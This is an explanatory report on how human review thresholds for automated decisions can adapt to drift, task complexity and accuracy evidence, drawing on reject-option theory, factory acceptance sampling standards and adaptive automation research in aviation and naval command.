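# Human review rules for automated decisions that adapt to operating regime, task complexity and accuracy

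## How a review threshold works, and why one threshold may not fit every situation

A human review rule determines which of an automated system's decisions a person must check before they take effect. Organisations use such rules where a system handles more cases than their staff could. Banks use them for loan applications, hospitals for scans, online platforms for posts, and software companies for the actions of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. Automation saves little labour if people check every case, but if they check none, every error reaches a customer, a patient or a running program.

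Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and step in when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. It also warns that overseers miss errors and sometimes introduce new ones. An *oversight trigger* turns established criteria into a definite rule for when a person must review, approve or take over an automated decision. For AI agents, *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) gives examples such as an action with a large financial effect, a confidence score below some level, and a case unlike those the system has met before. It recommends that such conditions be adjustable as the system's performance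 changes.

The simplest trigger for human review compares one score with one fixed cut-off. Several fields, from factory inspection in the 1940s to coding agents in 2026, have studied parts of the question of whether that cut-off should change with operating conditions, task complexity and evidence of accuracy. No standard design combines all three factors.

### A loan office and its terms

A loan office might use a system that approves or rejects most applications without human review. Such lending is now common. The online lending marketplace Upstart reports that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side, and PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives a figure of 91% for the third quarter of 2025. To *escalate* an application is to send it to a staff member instead of letting the system decide. The system gives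 each application a score, and the *review threshold* is the score at which an application is escalated.

The office needs an *accuracy signal*, meaning some evidence of how often decisions are right. The most direct kind is an audited outcome, which shows whether the borrower repaid or whether a senior underwriter reached the same answer on reviewing the file. Outcomes arrive late, and an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected never gets the chance to repay. Audits also need many cases. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calculates that an auditor who finds no errors must have checked about 2,995 independent items to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Items that share a template or a supplier are not independent, so audits that include them must check more.

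A confidence score, the system's own estimate of the chance that its decision is right, is available immediately, as are proxies such as disagreement between the system and a reviewer. The usefulness of a confidence score depends on its *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the applications to which it gives 80% confidence. A system can rank its cases correctly by certainty and still be miscalibrated, for example by reporting 95% confidence where 80% would be accurate. This is a problem for an office that reviews every application below a certain confidence, but not for one that always reviews its hundred least certain applications a day, because that office uses only the ranking. Even a system that is well calibrated on average may be miscalibrated within subgroups, which, as Lonkar notes, the usual summary measure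 can hide. The office's system might be overconfident about self-employed applicants and underconfident about salaried ones, with the two errors cancelling in the total.

A *regime* is a period or set of conditions in which the system's error rates stay roughly stable. For example, a lender enters a new regime when a recession changes which borrowers lose their income. This is a case of *drift*, a change in conditions after which the same score corresponds to a different error rate. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models drift mathematically as random movement among a few reliability states, with the same risk score meaning a higher expected loss in the worse states.

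*Task complexity* refers to properties of the task itself, such as the number of steps, inputs and dependencies. Robert Wood's 1986 measure, for example, counts the distinct acts a task requires and the pieces of information they draw on. A loan application from a salaried employee with one payslip is simple. It would be complex if the applicant owned two companies, had income in a foreign currency and had a co-signer whose debts depended on one of the companies, even if a veteran underwriter found it easy.

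### Deriving the threshold

Let a be the chance that the system's decision on an application is wrong, and h the chance that the decision is still wrong after a person has reviewed it. Let L be the cost of a review and W the cost of a wrong decision. If the system decides alone, the office pays W with probability a, so the expected cost is aW. If a reviewer looks at the application, the office pays L for certain and W with probability h, which makes L + hW. Review is therefore the cheaper course when

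aW > L + hW,

and, after subtracting hW from both sides and dividing by W, when

a − h > L/W.

The left side is the reduction in error from the review, and the right side is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

The same condition can be written as a confidence threshold. If q = 1 − a is the chance that the system is right, review is worthwhile when q < 1 − h − L/W. If the right-hand side is zero or less, review is never worthwhile, however unsure the system is. Lonkar derives this version for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and concludes that no single confidence threshold can be best across fields with different error costs, review costs and reviewers.

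With a perfect reviewer, h is zero and the rule is to escalate when confidence is below 1 − L/W. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that for a perfectly calibrated system this is the one threshold that minimises expected cost. The idea is much older. Its classic version is the reject rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern recognition, which allows a machine reading characters, for example, to decline to identify one. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the rule as rejecting whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, with the best threshold determined by the relative costs of error and rejection. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error costs 1 and a rejection 0.2, so the machine should decide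 only when it is more than 80% sure. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the fixed-cost result to an earlier paper by Chow, from 1957.

Chow's rule assigns a cost to rejecting a case but doesn't specify what happens to it afterward. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost c that varies from case to case, so the threshold, 1 − c, varies too. To account for human review, c can include the reviewer's expected errors as well as the reviewer's time. Then c = h + L/W, and Chow's rule becomes identical to the loan office's condition.

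Some organisations cannot say what a review costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which the designer sets a maximum error rate for the cases the machine keeps, and the machine keeps as many as it can within that limit. Other organisations know the cost but have too few reviewers, so the threshold is set by *review capacity*, the number of cases reviewers can handle with acceptable care in a given time. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that when the share of cases going to people is capped, the best policy escalates a case if the machine's expected error exceeds the human's by more than a cut-off that depends on the cap. The loan office would rank its applications by this difference, a − h, and review them from the top until its reviewers ran out of time. Ranking by a alone would generally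 give a different list.

Using a single W is also a simplification, because different kinds of wrong decision can have different costs. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. In their illustrative scenario, a missed warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing once its chance of error passes 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" once it passes about 33%. A lender that loses more on a default than on turning away a good customer would likewise review approvals at a lower chance of error than rejections. The loan example below uses a single W to keep the arithmetic simple.

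### What a calibration error does

Suppose the system overstates its confidence by a constant μ, so that an application with true confidence q is reported as q + μ. The office escalates an application when q + μ is below its threshold, or equivalently when q is below the threshold minus μ. With a threshold of 0.90 and an overstatement of 0.15, the office reviews only the applications on which the system is less than 75% likely to be right. Those between 75% and 90% go through without review, even though nobody has changed the threshold. If the system understates its confidence, reviewers instead spend time on applications that it could have handled. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

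An office that knew the bias μ could cancel its effect by adding μ to the threshold. But the bias is rarely constant, which is an argument for using more than one threshold. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported that this worked better on remote-sensing images.

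However, Chow's rule is hard to improve on when a classifier is already well calibrated, and a more complex method can do worse. For the river classifier, Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the classifier's errors from six groups of signals, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. The second model ranked errors slightly better than raw confidence did, but the policy built on it had a loss of 0.567 review units a day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule on raw confidence. Yu and colleagues point to the 1% threshold for "safe" predictions, which required the second model to estimate very small risks from only 1,195 training examples.

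### Three kinds of application

Suppose a review costs 10 and a wrong decision costs 100, in the same currency. L/W is then 0.10, so a review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than ten percentage points. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

| Applications | System wrong (a) | Wrong after review (h) | Gap (a − h) | Expected cost, system alone | Expected cost, with review | Cheaper course |
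|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, normal conditions | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 5 | 12 | System decides |
| Complex, normal conditions | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 30 | 38 | System decides |
| Simple, after drift | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 20 | 12 | Review |

Simple applications in normal conditions are clearly not worth reviewing. The reviewer would catch three errors per hundred applications, which is worth an average of 3 per application, but each review costs 10. After drift, simple applications are worth reviewing because the system has become less accurate on them and the reviewer has not.

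Human review is not worth its cost for the complex applications, even though the system gets nearly a third of them wrong. A person gets 28% of them wrong, so the office would pay 10 per application for an improvement worth 2.

Suppose the office uses the perfect-reviewer rule and escalates everything below 0.90. It handles the simple applications correctly in normal conditions, but it sends the complex ones, at 0.70 confidence, to review and loses 8 on each. If the score for simple applications still reads 0.95 after drift, when 0.80 would be accurate, the office automates applications it should review and loses 8 on each of those too. Recalibration fixes the drift case because the corrected score of 0.80 falls below the threshold. It doesn't fix the complex applications, because their scores were already accurate and the loss comes from h, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

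Complexity matters to the decision to escalate because it can change the gap between machine error and reviewer error, which can widen, narrow or even reverse as tasks become harder. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on 140,000 car loan applications. Human and algorithmic underwriters did about equally well on low-risk, less complex loans, but the humans did worse on riskier and more complex ones while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the more complex loans and to those where an underwriter's interests may differ from the lender's. The experiment compared people and machines deciding alone, so it does not measure how well a person corrects a machine's draft decision. Still, a lender with results like these would have little reason to treat complexity as a ground for human review.

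In a contrasting example from medicine, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examined the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of the images and an algorithm on 4%, but dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and far more than its average on a small group of others, so doctors could skip the easy images and spend that time on the ones the algorithm often got wrong. Finding the right division requires estimating both the human and the algorithm's error rates for each case, and the human rate is usually harder to estimate.

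Even a good reviewer can lower accuracy if the classifier is right more often on the escalated cases. Yu and colleagues calculated that the classifier in the river system was already right about 93% of the time on those cases, so a reviewer had to beat 93% to improve accuracy. In their simulation, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the accuracy of the whole process from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers made their mistakes at random. Real reviewers may well make more of their mistakes on cases that are also hard for the classifier, which would make any advantage over the classifier smaller than their average accuracy suggests.

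### When neither is good enough

For the complex loans, the table's answer is "system decides", but following it would mean automating decisions with a 30% error rate. The inequality shows only which of two options has the lower expected cost, not whether either is acceptable. At an expected cost of 30 per application, the office has good reason to look for a third option. If requesting audited accounts costs 15 in staff time and delay and cuts the error rate to 5%, the expected cost falls to 20. It would also fall to 20 if a specialist, at the usual cost of review, got only 10% of these applications wrong, and human review would then be worthwhile. If neither option is available, the office can decline to decide such applications until it has a process that works.

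Lonkar's rule allows for this possibility. The organisation first sets maximum error rates for the facts that matter most and a limit on the amount of review. If no threshold meets all these limits, the system does not qualify for autonomous processing, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. Sending every case to review is not automatically safe either. When Yu and colleagues applied their river classifier to ten stations where it had not trained, its error rate ranged from 34% to 83%. Their safeguard flagged every day as unfamiliar and sent it to review. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming that the reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number.

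### The general form

A *regime-conditioned rule* is an oversight trigger whose threshold or amount of review changes with the regime. With complexity and reviewer load added, and with s for the confidence that the system reports, the loan office's rule is to escalate when

s < 1 − h − L/W + μ,

where μ, the overstatement of confidence, depends on the regime and the complexity group, and h depends on the complexity group and on how busy the reviewers are. For simple applications in normal conditions the threshold comes to 0.88, and a score of 0.95 passes. For complex ones it drops to 0.62, and a score of 0.70 passes. After drift, with μ at 0.15, the threshold for simple applications rises to 1.03, higher than any score the system can give, so every one of them goes to a person until someone recalibrates the system.

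Load matters because reviewers tire and queues grow. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability declines as escalations accumulate, so a guard that escalates too often makes its own reviewer less reliable. In Wang and Rachev's model, each escalated case also delays the ones behind it. If a surge in post-drift applications raised h in the loan office from 0.02 to 0.12, the gap would shrink to 0.08 and review would no longer be worthwhile, costing 22 per application against 20 without it.

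All of this assumes that the office knows a, h and μ for each group and regime. It cannot estimate them from reviewed cases alone, because the trigger selects unusual cases. The office also needs a *random audit*, in which people check a random sample of the applications the system decided alone and use it to estimate the error rate of the rest. It has to audit its reviewers in the same way, because h, like a, must be measured.

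## Factory inspection: checking everything after an error, and a sample after a good run

By the 1940s, factories had rules for acting on the results of random audits. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. During the Second World War, the US armed forces developed sampling tables for goods that arrive in batches. Under both the plan and the tables, inspectors check more items after bad results and fewer after good ones.

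### Dodge's plan for a production line

Dodge's first plan, CSP-1, has two settings: a run length i, also called the clearing number, and a sampling fraction f. The inspector follows three steps, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random.
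3. On finding a defective item, go back to step 1.

Let p be the defect rate, the chance that any one item is defective. Full inspection lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) items on average, which is the usual formula for the wait until i successes in a row. During sampling, the chance that the next item is both defective and inspected is fp, so sampling lasts 1/(fp) items on average, and the inspector checks a fraction f of them. Dividing the items inspected in the two phases by all the items produced in them gives the long-run share inspected:

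f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

With i = 50, f = 0.1 and 1% of items defective, full inspection lasts about 65 items and sampling about 1,000, of which the inspector checks 100. The inspector therefore checks about 165 of 1,065 items, or 16%. With 5% defective, full inspection lasts about 240 items and sampling about 200, of which the inspector checks 20. That is about 260 of 440 items, or 59%. The share of items checked rises with the defect rate, without anyone having to estimate that rate or decide that conditions have changed.

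The plan's purpose, according to Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, is to hold the percentage of defective items in the accepted product down to a chosen low figure. If inspectors replace every defective item they find with a good one, the defect rate after inspection is p times the share of items that nobody inspected. For the same settings:

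| Defect rate before inspection | Share inspected | Defect rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The last column rises and then falls because a good process produces few defects to miss, while a bad one keeps the inspector on full inspection almost all the time. The highest value the column can reach, here about 2.2%, is the *average outgoing quality limit*. A factory chooses i and f to set this limit. Raising either one lowers the limit but requires more inspection.

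The limit applies to the long-run average, but a particular stretch of production can be much worse. Each defect that arrives during sampling has a one-in-ten chance of being inspected, so on average nine get through before the inspector finds one. This number doesn't depend on the defect rate. If the rate jumps from 1% to 5% during sampling, the nine defects arrive sooner, and about 200 items go by before full inspection resumes.

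### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Buyers who receive goods in lots, or batches, can't use a rule that reacts to each item. Their inspectors draw a random sample from each lot and reject the lot if the sample contains too many defects. According to *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the military standard MIL-STD-105A combined three sets of wartime and post-war work on such sampling in 1950. The American National Standards Institute adopted a later version as Z1.4 in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it with minor changes as ISO 2859 in 1974.

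The last military revision, MIL-STD-105E, is the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The buyer first chooses an acceptable quality level, the worst average defect rate that would still be satisfactory. Inspection starts at a normal level of strictness and can then be tightened, which makes lots harder to pass, or reduced, which usually means smaller samples. The military standard is no longer in force. Document Center's *MIL-STD-105 › Historical Revision Information* lists three cancellation notices, and the last, from February 2008, named Z1.4 and a newer military standard, MIL-STD-1916, as replacements.

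The current international version is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of ISO 2859-1. The ISO conditions in the table below come from a chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. ISO lists no change to these conditions among the third edition's main changes.

| Switch | MIL-STD-105E | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 lots fail out of 5 or fewer in a row | 2 lots fail out of 5 or fewer in a row |
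| Tightened to normal | 5 lots in a row pass | 5 lots in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | All of these hold: the last 10 lots passed (some plans require more); their samples had no more defects in total than a table allows; production is steady; reduced inspection is desirable | The switching score, a running score of results under normal inspection, is at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | Any of these happens: a lot fails; a sample falls between the limits for passing and failing; production becomes irregular or delayed; other conditions warrant it | 1 lot fails |
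| Tightened to a stop | 5 lots in total fail on tightened inspection | 5 lots fail on tightened inspection |

Under the military standard, only a lot's first inspection counts towards tightening, loosening or stopping, so a producer can't earn a return to normal inspection by removing the defective items and resubmitting the same lots. Inspectors also keep a separate count for each class of defect, so the number of trivial scratches doesn't affect how strictly they inspect for dangerous faults. After a stop, sampling resumes only once the producer has taken corrective action, starting at the tightened level.

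The third edition of the ISO standard adds a fourth level, skip-lot inspection, in which the buyer accepts some lots without inspecting them. In ISO's final draft of the standard (2025), a producer with a satisfactory quality assurance system can qualify on the results of the ten preceding lots. Inspectors then examine two lots in every five, chosen at random. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports plans to revise the American Z1.4 in turn.

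### Why leaving takes more lots than entering

Inspectors tighten inspection after two failed lots but relax it again only after five lots in a row pass. The main statistical reason is that a failure is usually much stronger evidence than a pass.

Suppose an inspector samples 125 items from each lot. A lot passes normal inspection with up to three defective items in the sample, and tightened inspection with up to two. Under normal inspection, about 4% of lots fail if they come from a good process, with 1% of items defective, and about 52% fail if they come from a bad one, with 3% defective. A failure is therefore about 14 times as likely with the bad process as with the good one, and two failures in a row are about 190 times as likely.

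Under tightened inspection, the good process passes 87% of its lots and the bad one 27%, so a single pass is only about three times as likely under the good process. Four passes in a row are about 100 times as likely, and five about 330 times. In this example, an inspector would need five passes to outweigh two consecutive failures. The rule for leaving tightened inspection often requires more passes than are needed to outweigh the failures that triggered it, because those two failures needn't be consecutive. If three passes separate them, the whole sequence is only about 24 times as likely under the bad process.

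The longer requirement also keeps a bad process from returning to normal inspection after a little luck. Under tightened inspection, the process with 3% defective has about a 0.15% chance of passing any given five lots in a row, compared with about 50% for the good process with 1% defective. The bad process is usually stopped instead, because it collects five failures after about seven lots on average. The requirement also delays good producers who were unlucky, since the process with 1% defective needs about eight lots, on average, to return to normal inspection.

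CSP-1 has the same asymmetry in a stronger form, since one defect starts full inspection and it takes i good items in a row to end it. ISO describes the move to tightened inspection as automatic protection for the consumer, but when inspection could be relaxed, a responsible authority decides whether to reduce it. *MIL-STD-1916* goes further, allowing a return from tightened to normal inspection only if the producer has also corrected the cause of the defects. As a related safeguard, the coding agent Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

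### Replacing the items with decisions

The arithmetic doesn't require a physical product. ISO lists data, records and administrative procedures among the things inspectors can sample. ISO's draft technical report *Sampling-based conformity assessment* extends acceptance sampling to AI classifiers. It treats each object and its assigned class together as one unit, which counts as good if the classification is correct. The loan office could likewise treat each automated decision as an item and its reviewer as the inspector.

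With i = 50 and f = 0.1, however, the office would review far too much. Its simple applications have an error rate of 5% in normal conditions, so it would review 59% of them, even though each review costs 10 and saves only 3 on average. This happens because the settings are chosen to limit outgoing errors, without considering the cost of review. With a run length of ten, the office would review 16% of applications at a 5% error rate and 51% at the post-drift rate of 20%. That suits its costs better, but about half the post-drift applications would still go unreviewed when reviewing them would have been worth the cost. The draft report's utility-based method addresses this problem by weighing the costs of testing against the losses from bad items and the benefits of accepting good ones.

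Inaccurate reviewers undermine the plan more than high costs do. The average outgoing quality limit assumes that an inspector who looks at a defective item sees the defect, and the draft report leaves inspection error for later work. Suppose a loan reviewer catches only half of the system's errors. Runs of apparently correct decisions get longer, so the plan relaxes too soon. At a 5% error rate with i = 50, the share reviewed drops from 59% to 28%, and the error rate after review rises from 2.0% to 4.3%. The limit also no longer holds, because at a system error rate of 20% the reviewer would look at nearly every application and still leave more than 10% of them wrong. Unjustified objections cause unnecessary review. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of correct decisions would review 23% of the output of a system that never made a mistake.

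The inspector must also learn immediately whether an item is defective. Mikami notes that Dodge's plan applies only to characteristics that inspectors can check without destroying the item, since testing every fuse by blowing it would leave none to sell. Loan outcomes are usually known only after a delay. If the office decides 1,000 more applications before it learns of the first default, and the error rate has risen to 5%, about 45 wrong decisions will go unreviewed. A senior underwriter can give an opinion sooner, but this brings back the problem of reviewers who make mistakes.

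Dodge's calculation also assumes that the process is in *statistical control*. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as every item having the same chance of a defect, independently of the others. Automated decisions can easily break both conditions. A faulty software update can affect every application after it, and Lonkar's documents from a shared template tend to go wrong together.

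*A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that CSP-1 limits the average outgoing defect rate even without statistical control, but the limit is higher than Dodge's. In the worst case, every item is good during full inspection and every item is defective once sampling begins. With i = 50 and f = 0.1, each cycle would then contain 50 good items followed by an average of ten defective ones, nine of which get through. The outgoing defect rate would be nine in 60, or 15%, about seven times Dodge's limit of 2.2%. No real lending system would fail in step with its inspection schedule, but the example shows how much Dodge's limit depends on a stable error rate.

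Grouping the decisions can reduce this problem. ISO tells users to apply its standard separately to each producer and each production process. For the loan office, that would suggest keeping separate counts for simple and complex applications, and starting a new count when the supplier installs a new version of the system. The draft report also includes a method that gives older results less weight, so that a long good record under earlier conditions doesn't delay the response to new ones. Rare errors remain difficult for any rule that counts failures. The Department of Defense warns that its tables, which start at an acceptable quality level of 0.01%, don't suit products with defect rates measured in parts per million.

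None of these plans uses information about the individual case. The Department of Defense defines a sample as units drawn at random "without regard to their quality", so during sampling an application with a confidence of 0.55 is no more likely to reach a reviewer than one with 0.99. A confidence threshold would send only the first to a reviewer, which is a better use of the reviewer's time if the scores are informative.

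The office could combine the two methods by using a threshold to choose which applications to review and its random audit to decide when to move the threshold. It would have to base that decision on the audit results alone. Low-confidence applications contain more errors, so including them could keep the office in its strictest state even when the system as a whole was working normally.

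## Flight simulators and naval command: shifting work between person and machine

Dodge's plan and the military tables change how much an inspector checks, but they assume that the inspector's performance stays the same. People who supervise machines can become overloaded, and they can also stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Engineers and psychologists in aviation and defence have tried to allow for this with *adaptive automation*, which shifts tasks between operator and machine during the work.

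Designers traditionally divided work between person and machine once, at the design stage. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists some traditional ways to do it: give each function to whichever is better at it, automate everything a machine can do, or look for the most economical division. An adaptive system instead has several possible divisions of work and a trigger that switches between them. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also titled *Adaptive Automation*, use the term "invoking threshold" for the value at which the trigger acts. This threshold serves the same purpose as the loan office's review threshold.

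Most of these systems shift work to the machine when a pilot or naval officer is overloaded, because the person's performance is then in doubt. Factory inspection moves work in the opposite direction, becoming stricter after failed lots because the product is in doubt.

### Five families of trigger

*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2009) takes a list of five kinds of trigger from Wilson and Russell's 2007 work on uninhabited aircraft.

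| Trigger | What it responds to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical events | An incident that could endanger the mission | It assumes that the event overloads the operator, which may not be so |
| Operator performance | Slower or less accurate work | Experimenters often measure it with an artificial second task, which is impractical in real operations |
| Physiology | Brain activity, heart rate and similar measures | The body reacts with a delay, and extra effort can keep performance up under a high workload |
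| Cognitive models | A prediction of workload, or of the operator's intentions | The model is an approximation and may not fit a particular person |
| Hybrids | Two or more of the above | Designers must decide how to weigh the signals |

In the loan office, a surge of applications would be a critical event, and a rise in the mistakes a senior underwriter finds in a reviewer's work would be a performance trigger.

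Operators can also ask for the change themselves, which some researchers call adaptable rather than adaptive automation. De Greef and Arciszewski object that an overloaded operator would probably neglect the extra job of asking, but the evidence is more favourable than that. In a 2012 experiment by Kidwell and colleagues, which O'Hara and Higgins describe, students supervising several simulated vehicles performed better when they chose the level of automation than when their own performance set it, although their workload was higher. A year later, Li and colleagues combined operator commands with a performance trigger for a simulated robot arm, and the results generally favoured the combination over either alone.

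### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) ran the best-known experiment on returning work to a person, reported in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight. They handled tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated system watched the engines, and they also had to notice when that system failed.

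The groups differed in what happened in the middle of the second session:

- In the model-based group, everyone took over engine monitoring for ten minutes and then handed it back to the automation.
- In the performance-based group, a participant took over for the same ten minutes only if their monitoring up to then had missed a set criterion.
- In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

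All the groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes it was running. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures when the automation resumed. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. If that is a relative gain, a person who had caught 30% of failures would then catch about 50%.

One explanation for the poor start is complacency. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as tracking and fuel management did here. People who approve a coding agent's actions one by one may also pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computational model that reproduces both the complacency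 and the benefit of returning control from time to time.

The benefit of the accuracy condition is less clear. Both adaptive groups improved relative to continuous automation, so the experiment supports including a period of manual control. It gives no strong reason to think that assigning manual control based on accuracy improves monitoring more than assigning it to everyone on a schedule. Detection was low in every group beforehand, so many participants in the performance-based group may have failed to meet the criterion. If nearly all of them did, the two groups received nearly the same treatment.

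The condition could still save labour, because anyone who is monitoring well can continue with other work. But it requires measuring how accurately people monitor. The experimenters could do this because they knew when the engine system had failed, whereas an office would have to audit its reviewers or give them some applications with known errors.

An experimenter can test whether a trigger is better than a schedule by using a *yoked* control group, in which each member gets the same changes at the same times as a partner in the adaptive group, regardless of their own state. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2003 study of this kind by Sebok and colleagues, in which students tracked a moving target and received automated help when their brain activity indicated a rising workload. They tracked better and reported less workload than a yoked group and a group that received help at random, so the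 timing of the help mattered, not just the amount. However, Sebok's trigger moved work to the machine, and the study didn't test whether people noticed automation failures. In 2020 O'Hara and Higgins knew of only one direct test of whether adaptive automation helps people manage such failures, the 1996 experiment.

### The same signal, two responses

In the performance-based group, poor performance led to more manual work, whereas many other designs respond to it by automating more. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), 17 students controlled the water levels of two simulated reservoirs, watched four gauges and responded to a bar that turned red. In the machine-controlled conditions, the computer took over the gauges when a student's performance fell below a set level.

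Each response suits a different cause of falling performance. Montgomery's students were busy, so reducing their workload could help them. Parasuraman's participants were neglecting a task that the machine was doing for them, and more automation would have given them less reason to look at it. Falling performance alone doesn't distinguish the two causes, so a trigger needs other evidence, such as the person's workload.

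Montgomery also studied how a system should switch back. In the first experiment, students performed best overall when the computer automated the gauges based on both the main task and the secondary ones, and the student decided when to take them back. But those students relied heavily on the automation. Students made more mode errors (responding to gauges the computer was already handling) when the computer initiated transfers, especially when it did so in both directions.

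A second experiment compared a fixed threshold with a stricter rule that required performance to keep changing after passing the threshold. The stricter rule improved performance without heavy reliance on automation, but performance on the secondary task declined slightly. Evidence suggested that the stricter rule also led to fewer mode errors. Signalling students to make the switch themselves, instead of just informing them of it, also reduced these errors.

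Requiring a change to persist, like the factory rule that five lots must pass before inspection returns to normal, prevents a brief fluctuation from changing the regime. O'Hara and Higgins warn that a score drifting back and forth across a single threshold could change the division of work every few seconds. Less frequent switching can also be harmful. They also review a 2011 study by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues in which more automation helped students on a simulated reconnaissance mission at every level of load, but switching reduced their performance when they were busiest. For those students, leaving the automation on might have been better than adapting it.

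### A naval command centre

De Greef and Arciszewski apply adaptive automation to a warship's command centre. The ship's combat management system represents each nearby aircraft or vessel as a *track*. For each track, the crew or the system must determine the type of craft, identify it as friendly, neutral or hostile, assess the threat, and decide whether to use force.

The operator and the machine do this work at the same time and store their conclusions separately. The machine therefore has its own view of every track, even those that the operator is handling. Four levels of automation determine how the system uses that view:

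| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its view when the operator asks for it |
| Consent | Compares the two views and alerts the operator to differences |
| Veto | Acts on its own view and alerts the operator, who can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task completely |

The design adjusts workload by changing how many tracks the operator handles for each task. For example, the machine might identify most of the civilian aircraft while the operator continues to identify everything else. A loan office could similarly automate some groups of applications and leave people in charge of others.

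Work moves to the machine in two ways. In *local aiding*, the machine handles a single track that the operator has missed or put off. It steps in when time is nearly up, which at sea usually means that something has come too close. This happens, for example, when the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain distance, or when nobody has identified a track by the time it reaches a critical range. Local aiding can start even if the operator is not overloaded and was just looking elsewhere.

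*Global aiding* relieves an overloaded operator. It first takes over the tasks that the operator can give up with the least harm to their understanding of the situation, and returns tasks when the workload falls. If global aiding worked perfectly, local aiding would never be necessary, because the operator would always have enough attention to spare.

### How the naval signals combine

The trigger for global aiding combines an estimate of the load on the operator with evidence of how well the operator is coping. The estimate uses a model by Mark Neerincx with three factors: the share of time the operator is occupied (which should not exceed 70 to 80%), switching between tasks or objects, and how demanding the information is to process.

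De Greef and Arciszewski estimate these factors from what is on the screen. They use the total number of tracks as a measure of the volume of work, and the number of different objects and tasks as a measure of switching. Complexity depends on the character of the tracks, because unknown, suspect and hostile tracks take more thought than friendly or neutral ones. These are properties of the situation, so the system can count them without asking how hard the operator finds the work. But the count of difficult tracks depends on how they are classified, and the operator's classification may differ from the machine's.

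It is harder to tell whether the operator is coping, because nobody has a list of correct answers during an operation. De Greef and Arciszewski count the differences between the operator's view and the machine's. An increasing number suggests that the operator's picture is out of date. They also measure how long the operator takes to respond to the resulting alerts. Either measure alone is unreliable, because few such events occur in any short period and response times vary widely.

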